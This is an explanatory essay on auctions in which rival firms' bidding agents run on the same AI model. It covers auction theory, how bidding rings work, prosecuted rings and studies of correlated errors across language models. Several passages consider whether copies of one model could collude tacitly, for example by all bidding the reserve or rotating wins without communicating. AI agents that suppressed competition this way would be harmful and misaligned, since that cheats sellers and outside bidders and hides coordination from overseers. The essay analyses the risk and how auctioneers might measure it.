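# Auctions whose bidders share an AI model: correlated bids, collusion and what can be done about them

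## What auction guarantees assume about the bidders

Governments auction oil leases, radio spectrum and building contracts, and search engines auction advertising space. For each common set of auction rules, economists have worked out how a bidder should bid and what price the seller can expect. Almost all of these results assume that bidders judge and act separately. Rival firms that use AI agents to bid may be relying on the same AI model, in which case that assumption needs checking.

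Software has placed bids for people for years. A proxy-bidding agent on an auction site raises its owner's bid in fixed steps up to a ceiling the owner has set. An agent built on a language model can also read the tender, estimate what the contract is worth and choose the bid. *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) simulates a market in which several advertisers want one sponsored slot in a chatbot's answer, and a language-model agent bids for each of them after reading the user's conversation.

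### Formats and values

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A second-price auction is the same except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises openly until one bidder remains. In procurement, a buyer invites offers to supply something, and the lowest bid wins. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), first-price rules are common in procurement, ascending auctions on platforms such as eBay, and second-price rules in search advertising.

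A bidder's best bid depends on what it knows about the object. Under the assumption of independent private values, each bidder knows what the object is worth to it, and that value gives no information about the others' values. The economist William Vickrey used this assumption in the first full analysis of auctions, in 1961. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the assumption as useful for analysis but rarely true in practice, since it does not fit any object whose resale value matters.

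In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. In the standard example, oil companies bid for a lease after each commissions its own survey, and each survey has its own error. The company with the most optimistic survey tends to bid highest, so the winner has usually overestimated the lease's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose that each of five surveys can be off by anything between −10 and +10, all equally likely. Any one survey is right on average, but the highest of the five is on average 6.7 too high, so a sensible bidder lowers its estimate accordingly. Robert Wilson's 1969 model of this case allows the estimates to be correlated, since they all track the same oil, but requires their errors to be independent.

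Most real auctions mix private and common values. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) gives the example of a painting. Its value to a buyer depends partly on the buyer's own taste, but also on whether it is authentic and how much it might resell for, and other bidders may know something useful about those last two.

### A baseline with five bidders

Take five bidders with independent private values, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100.

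In a second-price auction, each bidder should bid exactly its value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If a bidder with a value of 80 bids 90, the outcome changes only when the best rival bid is between 80 and 90, and the bidder then wins at a loss. If it bids 70, the outcome changes only when the best rival bid is between 70 and 80, and it then misses a profit. This holds whatever the rivals do, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. If five bidders' values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, they divide the range into six gaps that are equal on average. The highest value therefore averages 83.3, and the second-highest, which is the price the seller receives, averages 66.7.

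In a first-price auction a truthful bid earns nothing, so bidders bid below their values. Suppose the four rivals each bid 4/5 of value. A bid of $b$ beats any one of them with probability $b/80$, and all four with probability $(b/80)^4$. A bidder with value $v$ therefore maximises

$$(v-b)\left(\frac{b}{80}\right)^4 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $4(v-b)=b$, or $b=\tfrac{4}{5}v$. Bidding 4/5 of value is thus the best reply to rivals who do the same, which makes it an equilibrium. The seller collects 4/5 of the highest value, which is 83.3 on average, so expected revenue is again 66.7. Likewise, in procurement with five suppliers whose costs are uniform on 0 to 100, the buyer expects to pay 33.3 under either payment rule.

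The two formats match because of revenue equivalence. Milgrom and Weber state that, under independent private values, the seller's expected revenue equals the expected second-highest value in any auction where the highest-value bidder always wins and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing. The theorem assumes equilibrium bidding and describes novices poorly. In laboratory experiments reviewed by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, revenue equivalence failed even though the experimenters controlled the bidders' values.

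A seller can do slightly better than 66.7. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, derived the auction with the highest expected revenue under independent values. It ranks bidders by what economists now call virtual value: the bidder's value minus an allowance for the profit the seller must leave it because its value is hidden. If $F$ is the distribution of values and $f$ its density, the virtual value is

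$$v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

which here comes to $2v-100$. That is negative below 50, so the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, of 50. With five bidders the reserve lifts expected revenue only from 66.7 to 67.2, and it leaves the object unsold one time in 32. With a single bidder it lifts revenue from nothing to 25. How much the reserve matters depends on how many bidders are really competing.

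### What each guarantee needs

Truthful bidding remains optimal in a second-price auction however closely the bidders' values are correlated, provided each bidder knows its own value. The argument about the bidder at 80 did not depend on where the rivals' bids came from. If the value is partly common to all bidders, a rival's bid gives information about what the object is worth, and the argument no longer holds. Sheng and Guo prove truthfulness for a more elaborate auction with correlated private values, and their proof holds even when the seller has misestimated the correlation.

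The argument does assume that each bidder pursues only its own profit. Suppose the five bidders value the item at 90, 80, 40, 30 and 10. If everyone acts alone, the price is 80. If the second bidder stays out, the price is 40. The second bidder loses nothing, since it would have lost the auction anyway, and the winner saves 40, some of which it can pass to the second bidder as a side payment to share the gain from colluding. The two can therefore profit by misreporting together, even though no bidder can profit by misreporting alone. Economists call a mechanism group strategy-proof if no group can gain by misreporting together, and the second-price auction is not group strategy-proof once side payments are possible. Milgrom and Weber state at the outset that bidders "are assumed to behave competitively", and add in a footnote that theorists had so far paid no attention to collusion.

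Revenue equivalence and the 4/5 rule also require bidders' values to be independent. A bidder in effect chooses a probability of winning and the expected payment that goes with it. Milgrom and Weber explain that when values are independent, the expected payment for each probability is the same whatever the bidder's own value. When values are positively correlated, a bidder with a high value should expect strong rivals, so its expected payment for a given probability of winning differs from that of a bidder with a low value.

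The 4/5 rule fails if all five bidders always have the same value and know it. At a value of 80, the rule has everyone bid 64, which gives each bidder a one-in-five chance of earning 16, or 3.2 on average. A bidder who offers 65 instead wins outright and earns 15, so competition pushes the bids up to 80. For the general case of positively related estimates, Milgrom and Weber found that an ascending auction brings in at least as much on average as a second-price auction, which brings in at least as much as a first-price auction. The format can therefore matter to the seller even if every bidder is honest.

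Myerson's optimal auction also depends on the bidders' values being independent, which he calls "a strong assumption" before showing how strange the best auction becomes without it. In his example, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100. Both values are high with probability 1/3, both are low with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. The seller sells to a high bidder at 100 and makes anyone who reports 10 take a bet, in which they pay 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receive 15 if the other reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 breaks even on the bet on average, because the other bidder's value is also 10 with probability 2/3. A bidder with a value of 100 who reports 10 loses 15 on average from the bet, which cancels the expected gain from getting the object cheaply. The seller's expected revenue is 70, the entire expected value of the object.

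Myerson points out that the scheme has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10 and the seller gives the object away and also pays out 20. This weakness matters a good deal here, though other versions of the scheme remove that equilibrium. Brooks and Du (2021) object on more practical grounds to mechanisms that make bidders bet on one another's information, because the designer may not know how the information is correlated and the bidders may find the rules too complicated.

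Ignoring correlation reduced revenue only modestly in the one test with language-model bidders. In the main market that Sheng and Guo simulated, Myerson's auction earned 34.66 cents per slot when run as if values were independent, while an auction that used the correlation earned 37.84. A second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve earned 35.62. With private values, Myerson's auction also stays truthful under correlation, and the seller loses only the guarantee that no other auction would earn more.

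### What it means to share a model

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and then supplies to many customers for many purposes. A customer turns it into a bidding agent by adding instructions in ordinary language about whom the agent works for, what the object is worth to that firm and how aggressively to bid. One supplier might write "our cost is 60, protect the margin" and its rival "our cost is 70, win this contract". The two agents have different information and aims, but the same trained network turns both sets of instructions into bids. The two suppliers are same-model bidders, meaning that their agents run on the same underlying model, whatever their instructions.

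Agents given identical instructions can still bid differently, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software draws one at random. The sampling temperature controls how random that draw is. If an agent bids 64 with probability 0.8 and 65 with probability 0.2 at a temperature of 1, two copies drawing separately agree 68% of the time. Halving the temperature makes the more likely bid even more likely and raises agreement to 89%, while doubling it makes that bid less likely and lowers agreement to 56%. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), bids from two deployments of one model also grew less alike as the temperature rose.

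### How a shared model breaks the assumptions

Bidders who share an AI model may all make the same error in their estimates. Suppose five builders bidding for a tunnel ask the same model how hard the rock will be. If the model's estimate is too soft, all five bid too low. Wilson's auction model assumes independent errors. When the error is shared, the usual allowance for the winner's curse is the wrong correction, because the winner is no more optimistic than the losers. The shared estimate is also worth little to the firms that buy it. Milgrom and Weber report that in a first-price auction for an object of common value, a bidder whose information another bidder also holds can expect no profit, while a third bidder with a cruder estimate of its own may still make one.

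Bidders can also form independent estimates but share a bidding rule. This isn't a problem in itself, since all five bidders in the baseline follow the 4/5 rule, but it becomes one when the rule is bad. If every copy of a model habitually bids 60% of value, the seller's expected revenue falls from 66.7 to 50. A single bidder could gain by bidding more, but if all the bidders are copies, none does. A shared rule may also respond to something unrelated to value, such as the tender's wording, so that bids move together for no economic reason. Instructions make a large difference to this correlation. Rival bids had a correlation of 0.78 when Sheng and Guo told agents to judge the conversation, but only 0.06 when they told them to calculate.

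The remaining possibility is that the agents hold back from competing, with each bidding less than would serve it best in this auction because it expects the others to do the same and all of them to come out ahead. Only this is collusion in the ordinary sense. A builder who shares a wrong estimate of the rock or a clumsy bidding habit with the others is still trying to win on the best terms it can get. The seller may lose just as much money in those cases, but the remedy and the question of blame are different.

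Bidders can collude with or without an agreement. Those who agree to limit competition among themselves form a bidding ring. The OECD (2025) defines bid rigging as a conspiracy among companies that would otherwise compete, and notes that the conspirators commonly monitor one another and punish those who cheat. Tacit collusion needs no agreement or message. Each firm sees that undercutting would provoke the others, so it holds back, and prices stay away from the competitive level. The U.S. Supreme Court (1993), in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, described this process as "not in itself unlawful".

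US procurement rules make a similar distinction. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certificate of Independent Price Determination* (1985), a bidder certifies that it reached its prices independently, without consulting or agreeing with a competitor in order to restrict competition. Two firms that license the same model without communicating have made no such agreement. But the certificate also covers agreements about "the methods or factors used to calculate the prices offered", so firms that agreed to use one model to soften competition would appear to breach it, even if they never discussed prices.

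## Working out what a bidding ring needs

A bidding ring has to choose which member will win, share the gain, stop members from cheating, deal with bidders outside the ring and avoid notice. Economists have studied these tasks in theory and in the records of rings that prosecutors broke up. A shared AI model could take over some of them, but not all.

To see what a ring can gain, return to the five-bidder baseline with a second-price auction, and let four of the bidders form a ring. Only the ring's highest-value member bids, and it bids its full value. The price is then the ring's highest value or the outsider's value, whichever is lower. With values measured in hundreds, both exceed $x$ with probability $(1-x^4)(1-x)$, so the expected price is

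$$100\int_0^1 (1-x^4)(1-x)\,dx = 46.7 .$$

Without the ring, the seller's average revenue was 66.7, so the seller loses 20 and the ring gains 20. The outsider is unaffected, because it still wins whenever its value is highest and pays the highest of the other four values. The ring gains only when its members hold the two highest values, which happens 60% of the time and saves the ring 33.3 on average.

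### Choosing the winner and sharing the gain

The ring can't just ask its members what the object is worth to them and send whoever names the highest figure, since every member would exaggerate. A knockout auction, which is a private auction inside the ring, can give them a reason to be honest. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, describe one in which an outside agent acts as the ring's banker:

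1. The banker pays every member a fixed sum.
2. Each member gives the banker a sealed bid.
3. The member with the highest sealed bid goes to the seller's auction and bids that amount. The others stay out.
4. If this member wins, it pays the seller the auction price. If the second-highest bid in the knockout was above that price, it also pays the banker the difference.

Suppose the members' values are 90, 80, 30 and 10, and the outsider's is 40. The member with the value of 90 wins and pays 40 to the seller and 40 to the banker. It would have paid the same total of 80 in open competition, so it has the same reason to bid truthfully as in any second-price auction. The fixed sum doesn't depend on anyone's bid, so it gives no member a reason to exaggerate. Graham and Marshall set it at the expected gain divided by the number of members, which here is 5 each.

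The banker breaks even only on average. It pays out 20 at every auction and collects 40 in this example, but it collects nothing if the outsider wins. George Mailath and Peter Zemsky showed in 1991 that a ring doesn't need anyone to carry that risk. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) reports that payments under Mailath and Zemsky's scheme balance every time, even if some members tend to have higher values than others, and that no subgroup does better by breaking away. The scheme is hard to run, though. In *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (2010), Asker notes that it depends heavily on the distribution of each member's values, and he knew of no auction rules that would put it into practice.

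A simpler knockout works if every bidder has joined the ring and their values come from the same distribution. McAfee and McMillan (1992) found in *Bidding rings* that a ring with side payments in effect re-auctions the object among its members. In the version that Hendricks and colleagues describe, the members hold a first-price knockout. The winner buys from the seller at the reserve price and divides the difference between its knockout bid and the reserve equally among the losers. With five members and a reserve of zero, each member bids two-thirds of its value in equilibrium, less than the usual 4/5 because losers now get paid. A member with a value of 90 bids 60, buys the object for almost nothing and pays each of the other four 15.

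Dealers ran knockouts long before economists wrote down the theory. Asker recounts that 81 London booksellers formed a ring in 1919 at the sale of the Ruxley Lodge library. They paid the seller £3,161, then bid against one another in at least four further rounds, each with fewer dealers, and raised another £10,292 to share. Such rings were legal in Britain until 1927.

### Rings that cannot pay their members

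Side payments leave evidence, so some rings avoid them. McAfee and McMillan found that a ring that makes no side payments can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. Every member whose value exceeds the reserve price bids the reserve, and the seller breaks the tie at random.

That result assumes that the seller holds one first-price auction for one object, that the ring includes all the bidders and can dictate their bids, and that the bidders have independent private values from the same distribution. It is enough for that distribution to be one where the allowance in Myerson's virtual value never rises with the bidder's value $v$, as in the baseline, where the allowance is $100-v$.

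The ring uses a lottery because, without side payments, a member can prove that its value is high only by offering the seller more. Under the condition on the distribution, the ring would lose more from higher prices than it would gain by giving the object to the member who values it most. With five members and a reserve of zero, the lottery winner's value averages 50, so the ring earns 50 on average. That is three times the 16.7 the five would earn between them by competing, and no member has to reveal its value. A ring that always picked the member with the highest value would earn 83.3.

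### Stopping members from cheating

A member of a ring in a first-price auction can also cheat easily, by bidding slightly above the reserve and winning outright. Cheating is less of a threat in a second-price auction, because the ring's chosen winner bids its full value and a member with a lower value could outbid it only at a loss. This fits the common view that second-price and ascending auctions are more open to collusion than first-price ones. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2007) sets out to examine that view.

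*Collusion enforcement* (2022) points out that one strand of ring theory assumes the ring can control its members' bids and enforce side payments. Hendricks and colleagues report a finding by Lopomo, Marx and Sun that shows why this assumption matters. In first-price auctions where a ring can enforce payments but not bids, no scheme whose payments depend only on the values members report earns them more than competition would.

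Bidders who meet repeatedly can threaten to punish cheating with competition in later auctions. In the five-member lottery, each member earns 10 per auction on average, compared with 3.3 under competition. A member that values the object at 100 expects 20 from the lottery, but can gain an extra 80 by taking the object for itself. If the others then compete permanently, the cheat loses an average of 6.7 in every later auction. The threat deters cheating only if the member values profit in the next auction at 12/13 (92%) or more of the same profit today.

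A ring can also compensate its members with wins in future auctions instead of money. The simplest way is bid rotation, in which members take turns winning. In the baseline this earns the ring 50 per auction, the same as the lottery, because the member whose turn it is often isn't the one who values the object most. Andrzej Skrzypacz and Hugo Hopenhayn (2004) studied rings whose members never communicate, in auctions where the seller announces only who won. According to Hendricks and colleagues, Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn found that such a ring can do better than simple rotation by giving members who have won more often a lower chance of winning later, but that its profits stay well below what it would earn if the highest-value member always won at the reserve price.

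Communication helps a bidding ring collude. In Masaki Aoyagi's 2003 model, two bidders report their values to a coordinator before each auction. The coordinator tells the one with the higher report to bid the reserve price and the other to stay out. This alone would reward exaggeration, so the scheme sometimes switches to a series of auctions in which the bidder who reported the higher value loses some profit. If either bidder disobeys, competitive bidding follows. The scheme is more profitable for the bidders than taking turns, but it falls short of the maximum profit. Aoyagi (2007), in *Efficient Collusion in Repeated Auctions with Communication*, later found conditions under which bidders who communicate can come close to that maximum, even if their information is correlated. Communication can matter even when it isn't binding, and *Collusion through communication in auctions* reports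 dramatic effects in single laboratory auctions with two bidders.

### Outsiders and the seller

A ring in a second-price auction gains more from each bidder it recruits:

| Ring members, out of five bidders | Ring's expected gain | Gain per member | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 46.7 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0 |

Graham and Marshall, who interviewed ring members and auctioneers, found that rings invite anyone they expect to be competitive, and that two rings at one auction invariably merge. In first-price auctions, however, the ring's bidder offers less than it would if it faced more competition, so an outsider wins more often. Hendricks and colleagues note that some bidders may therefore earn more by staying out of the ring.

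Rings hide from the seller because a seller who knows about them can raise the reserve price. Graham and Marshall show that the best reserve price for the seller rises with the size of the ring. In the baseline, it is 50 with no ring, 65.4 against a ring of four and 69.9 against a ring of all five. Most of the profit of the ring of five comes from secrecy. It earns 33.6 per auction if the seller suspects nothing and keeps the reserve at 50, but only 15.4 if the seller sets the reserve at 69.9. That is barely more than the 14.8 its members would make by competing at a reserve of 50.

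Rings therefore fake competition. Members at ascending auctions make meaningless bids against one another, and in procurement they submit losing offers on purpose. Identical bids are harder to disguise, and Hendricks and colleagues say that such bids became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted numerous cases in the mid-twentieth century.

### The New York stamp ring

Eleven wholesale dealers belonged to a ring that rigged auctions of collectible stamps, mostly in New York, for 15 to 20 years until July 1997. Asker studied a year of its records, covering 1,781 lots. Members faxed sealed knockout bids to a taxi driver, whom the ring paid $30 an hour plus a fee for each auction. The driver worked out who had won and usually bid at the auction himself, up to the winning knockout bid. Members therefore had little opportunity to cheat, and the records contain no case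 of a member losing a knockout and then bidding against the ring.

One lot at Sotheby's in June 1997 drew knockout bids of $9,000, $8,000, $7,500 and $5,100, and the ring bought it for $6,750. The lowest bidder received nothing because it had bid less than the auction price. The winner shared the gain with the other two dealers. It kept half of the $750 between the auction price and the $7,500 bid, and the other two split the rest equally. It also kept half of the $500 between $7,500 and $8,000, and the rest went to the dealer who had bid $8,000. That dealer received $437.50 in all and the dealer who had bid $7,500 received $187.50, so the winner paid out $625.

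Unlike Graham and Marshall's fixed sum, these payments grew with the loser's bid, so members had a reason to bid more than a lot was worth to them. Asker estimates that a dealer with a value of $800 typically bid $877. Because the taxi driver used the winning bid as his limit, the ring paid more than the lot was worth to its own winner in 19% of its purchases. It still gained about $26 per lot won, or 72% of what a perfectly run ring would have made.

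The overbidding meant that the ring harmed outside bidders as well as sellers. On lots that the ring won, sellers received about 96% of the competitive price on average. The ring lowered the price in 27% of those cases, typically by 17%, and may have raised it in others. Asker estimates the seller's loss at $27 to $37 per lot, whereas treating the knockout bids as the dealers' true values would give $74. Outsiders were sometimes outbid by a ring that valued the lot less than they did, and sometimes won but paid more because the ring had bid too high. Their losses may have been as large as the sellers', but this is an upper bound, because the records don't show how many outsiders were bidding. The loss of efficiency was under 1% of the value of the lots. Asker thinks it could be larger if the ring drove other bidders away, but he could not test this with his data. All these estimates come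 from lots on which exactly two ring members bid in the knockout, and they assume independent private values.

The ring also had trouble with some of its members. Three of the eleven seldom won knockouts but collected side payments at least as often as the rest, and one of them testified that he joined to "make money from these people as opposed to actually buying the stamps". In its early years the ring had expelled a member for similar behavior. Asker suggests that by the 1990s it may have kept such members because an expelled dealer could go to the authorities. A dealer who had never been a member eventually reported the ring.

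### School milk in Florida and Texas

Pesendorfer (2000), in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions*, compared two rings of dairies that supplied schools, using data on 4,077 contracts from 1980 to 1991. Ten firms in Florida and seven in Texas pleaded guilty to rigging bids. Each bidder had signed an affidavit that it had no agreement with anyone about prices. School boards announced every bid and bidder on the day of the auction, so a ring could immediately spot a member that broke the agreement and punish it at another auction the same season.

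The Florida ring appears to have used side payments. An indictment there describes compensation for firms that submitted rigged bids, and members' market shares varied widely, with one firm winning 7% of contracts in 1984 and 39% in 1988. Members kept only 35% of the contracts they had held before, while outsiders kept 70%. In Texas, Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of side payments. Members' shares stayed fairly steady, and 79% of contracts went to the firm that already held them. When a Texas member lost a district, another member won it 72% of the time, and the loser typically gained another district from the ring that year. Pesendorfer checked several innocent explanations for the difference between the states, such as too few rivals in Texas, and found that none explained it. The evidence that the Texas ring made no side payments is still indirect.

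Texas firms could do without side payments because there were about 136 contracts a year. Pesendorfer proposes a scheme in which each member ranks the contracts and the one that ranks a contract highest gets it, with a coin toss for ties. A member gains nothing by lying, because moving one contract up its list moves another down. Suppose two firms divide two contracts, with every cost drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. A coin toss for each contract gives an average cost of 50, and always choosing the cheaper firm gives 33.3. Ranking gives 41.7, which closes half of that gap with only two contracts. As the number of contracts grows, the scheme approaches the best a ring could achieve with side payments, provided that a firm's costs on different contracts are independent. McAfee and McMillan's lottery is the best that a ring without side payments can do for a single object, but a ring dividing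 many contracts can do better by ranking them.

### Which tasks a shared model could perform

A shared model would help a ring most by making its members' bids easier to predict. A builder can ask its own copy of the model what a rival with a cost of 70 would bid, and get a good idea of the rival's bidding rule. It can't learn the rival's actual cost this way, because that is in the rival's private instructions. The firms would still have to exchange information to choose the member with the lowest cost.

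The ring could do without that exchange in two cases. If the object has a common value, Hendricks and colleagues note, an all-inclusive ring loses nothing by choosing its winner at random. The same is nearly true if the firms rely on one model to value the object and all get much the same answer. The second case is McAfee and McMillan's lottery, in which members don't need to know each other's values. They only need to respond to the auction in the same way, by bidding the reserve, and copies of one model might do that without the firms communicating. Copies that all see who won earlier auctions could conceivably settle on a rotation too, though it would take experiments to find out whether they do.

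A shared model does not give a ring a way to move money. A bidding agent can pay a competitor only if its owner gives it access to an account, and the payment would leave the kind of record that helped convict the Florida dairies. A shared model also does not stop members from defecting, because each firm can rewrite its agent's instructions, switch to another model or overrule the bid. The member with a value of 100 still gains 80 by defecting. The taxi driver solved this problem for the stamp dealers by placing the bids himself. A bidding service that acts for several rivals could do the same, but a developer that only supplies them with the same model could not.

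A shared model also can't restrain bidders that don't use it, and in a first-price auction those bidders profit when the others bid low. A ring must avoid notice too. Firms whose agents coordinated without messages would leave no faxes for an investigator to find, but if they all bid the reserve price, the seller would see it as soon as the bids were opened.

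## Measuring how alike the bidders are

Two firms that run the same model may still bid quite differently, and two firms that run different models may make the same mistakes. An auctioneer who wants to know how far the bids depend on one another has to measure it. Researchers use three measures, which suit different purposes:

- The correlation of errors works for numerical estimates that someone can later check. If two models overestimate the hardness of the rock on the same tunnels, their errors have a high correlation. This measure suits auctions in which bidders have to estimate a common value.
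- The rate of identical wrong answers works for multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so researchers count only the questions that both got wrong. A very high rate is a sign that two models have a common origin.
- Residual correlation works for bids, which have no correct answer. The analyst predicts each bid from what everyone can observe about the lot, subtracts the prediction, and checks whether the remainders move together. This measure shows whether bids are linked in a way that the lots themselves don't explain.

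### Errors on questions with a known answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42% against 13% by chance. Two models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often.

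*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Some of this agreement may only reflect hard questions with a tempting wrong option. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added models from other developers.

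*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring difficulty from people's answers. Nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about 22 percentage points less than independent votes would have achieved. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 14% when measured on a finer scale, so shared difficulty is unlikely to account for all of it.

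Bidders usually need a number rather than a choice among options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. The models may have learned some outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 without the 154 questions on which Spiro suspected this.

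The figure of 0.77 overstates how similar the models' judgments are, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose that events have an even chance of happening, and two forecasters each say 50%, give or take an independent 20 points. Both will be off by about 50 points in the same direction each time, and over many events their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

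In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied a task closer to valuing a contract. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and measured errors in powers of ten. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83 across pairs. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflated that figure, and methods less sensitive to extremes gave 0.64 to 0.67. All the models guessed too high on small quantities and too low on large ones, but the correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers removed that trend. The models were fairly small, and none was a leading commercial system.

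The 0.83 compares each model's average error over about 350 answers to the same question. A firm that asks its agent once gets a single answer, which includes some random variation. The correlation between single answers was 0.59 for two different models and 0.91 for the same model, so 0.91 is the figure that applies when bidders share a model and each ask for one estimate.

A higher sampling temperature does little to correct such errors. In the Fermi study, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 changed the error of a team of ten agents by about 1% at most. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on correlation, using two-option questions about common misconceptions. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the error correlation between copies of a small Llama model fell from 0.85 to 0.54, still above the 0.40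 measured between different models.

### Residual correlation in bids

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* reports an experiment on bidding itself. The experimenters made sixty agents by giving twenty models from nineteen developers three different sets of instructions each. At each of five temperatures, the agents bid in 200 rounds of a first-price auction for invented orders. The orders differed in size, volatility, urgency, complexity, the number of competing bidders and the quoted spread.

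Residual correlation depends on what the analyst subtracts, so the experimenters calculated it for three imaginary auditors. The weakest auditor predicts bids from size and volatility alone, and a stricter one uses all six features. The strictest also allows for curved and combined effects of the features, and makes each prediction from a formula fitted to other rounds. At a temperature of 0.3 they would find the following:

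| Auditor | Two agents on one model | Two agents on different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| Six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| Six features, with curved and combined effects | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

The 95% interval around 0.053 runs from 0.030 to 0.078, so the copies' bids are probably correlated at this temperature, but only weakly. If a single common influence produces the correlation, that influence accounts for about 5% of the unexplained variation in each bid.

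Developers' averages ranged from +0.17 to −0.05. With 200 rounds and usually three pairs of agents per developer, chance alone would give these averages a standard deviation of about 0.04. The published interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.05, so much of the apparent difference between developers may be noise.

The correlation between copies fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.4. It went from 0.147 to 0.028 for the weakest auditor and from 0.070 to roughly zero for the strictest. The downward trend is statistically significant (p = 0.002). For the strictest auditor, however, the interval excludes zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. At a temperature of 0 the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.154, and at 0.6 the estimate is only 0.009.

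Residual correlation also misses some kinds of likeness. If every copy of a model bids 60% of value, an auditor who knows the values can predict each bid exactly, and no residual remains to correlate. The experimenters had to leave out models that bid nearly the same amount every time, although two copies of such a model would be the easiest to predict. An auctioneer should therefore compare the bidding rules as well as the residuals.

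### Why models share errors but not bids

The experimenters contrast their near-zero correlation between different models with Spiro's 0.77. They argue that the results differ because competent models all approach the right answer when forecasting, but a bid has no right answer, so it depends mostly on the model's own strategy.

Greater accuracy only partly explains why the models are alike. As forecasts approach the right answer, they become more alike and their errors shrink, but this can't explain why models pick the same wrong option. The models must share some mistakes, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text.

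Models can give similar answers even when a question has no right answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from three developers for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, though answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

Trading is closer to bidding, and different models did act alike when trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models respond to 64 market scenarios and subtracted each model's usual response to the gap between price and fair value. About half of the remaining variation was common to the models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. But the scenarios also varied in price momentum, volatility and analysts' views, which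 the researchers did not adjust for. They also averaged five responses per scenario, which removes random variation and so tends to raise the correlation.

Part of the contrast between forecasts and bids comes from what each study subtracts. Spiro's calculation leaves in everything about a question that might mislead a model, while the strictest auditor removes nearly everything about an order that might move a bid. Fortuna and Bertalanič did both calculations on the same answers. The errors in two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91 across questions, but it fell to between −0.01 and 0.03 after the average error on each question in each run was subtracted. Subtraction can therefore produce a near-zero correlation on factual questions too. It can't explain the whole contrast, because even the weakest auditor, who ignored four of the six features, found a correlation of only 0.023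 between different models' bids.

The task probably also affects how alike the bids are. The orders had no true worth that the agents could get wrong, whereas an agent bidding for a tunnel has to estimate the rock conditions. If different models make the same error in that estimate, their bids will reflect it. Sheng and Guo's advertising agents are some evidence for this, since their bids were far more alike when they judged the conversation than when they calculated, but that comparison was not between different models. A proper test would have different models bid in the same auction, with and without a fact to estimate.

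### Counting independent estimates

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent estimates. Suppose $n$ estimates have errors with the same variance $s^2$, and every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}.$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have a variance of $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

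$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten bidders are equivalent to about 1.3 independent bidders at Spiro's correlation of 0.77, and to about 6.8 at the correlation of 0.053 found between copies' bids. The 6.8 figure applies only to the unexplained part of the bids, so the bidders may still share an error about the object's value.

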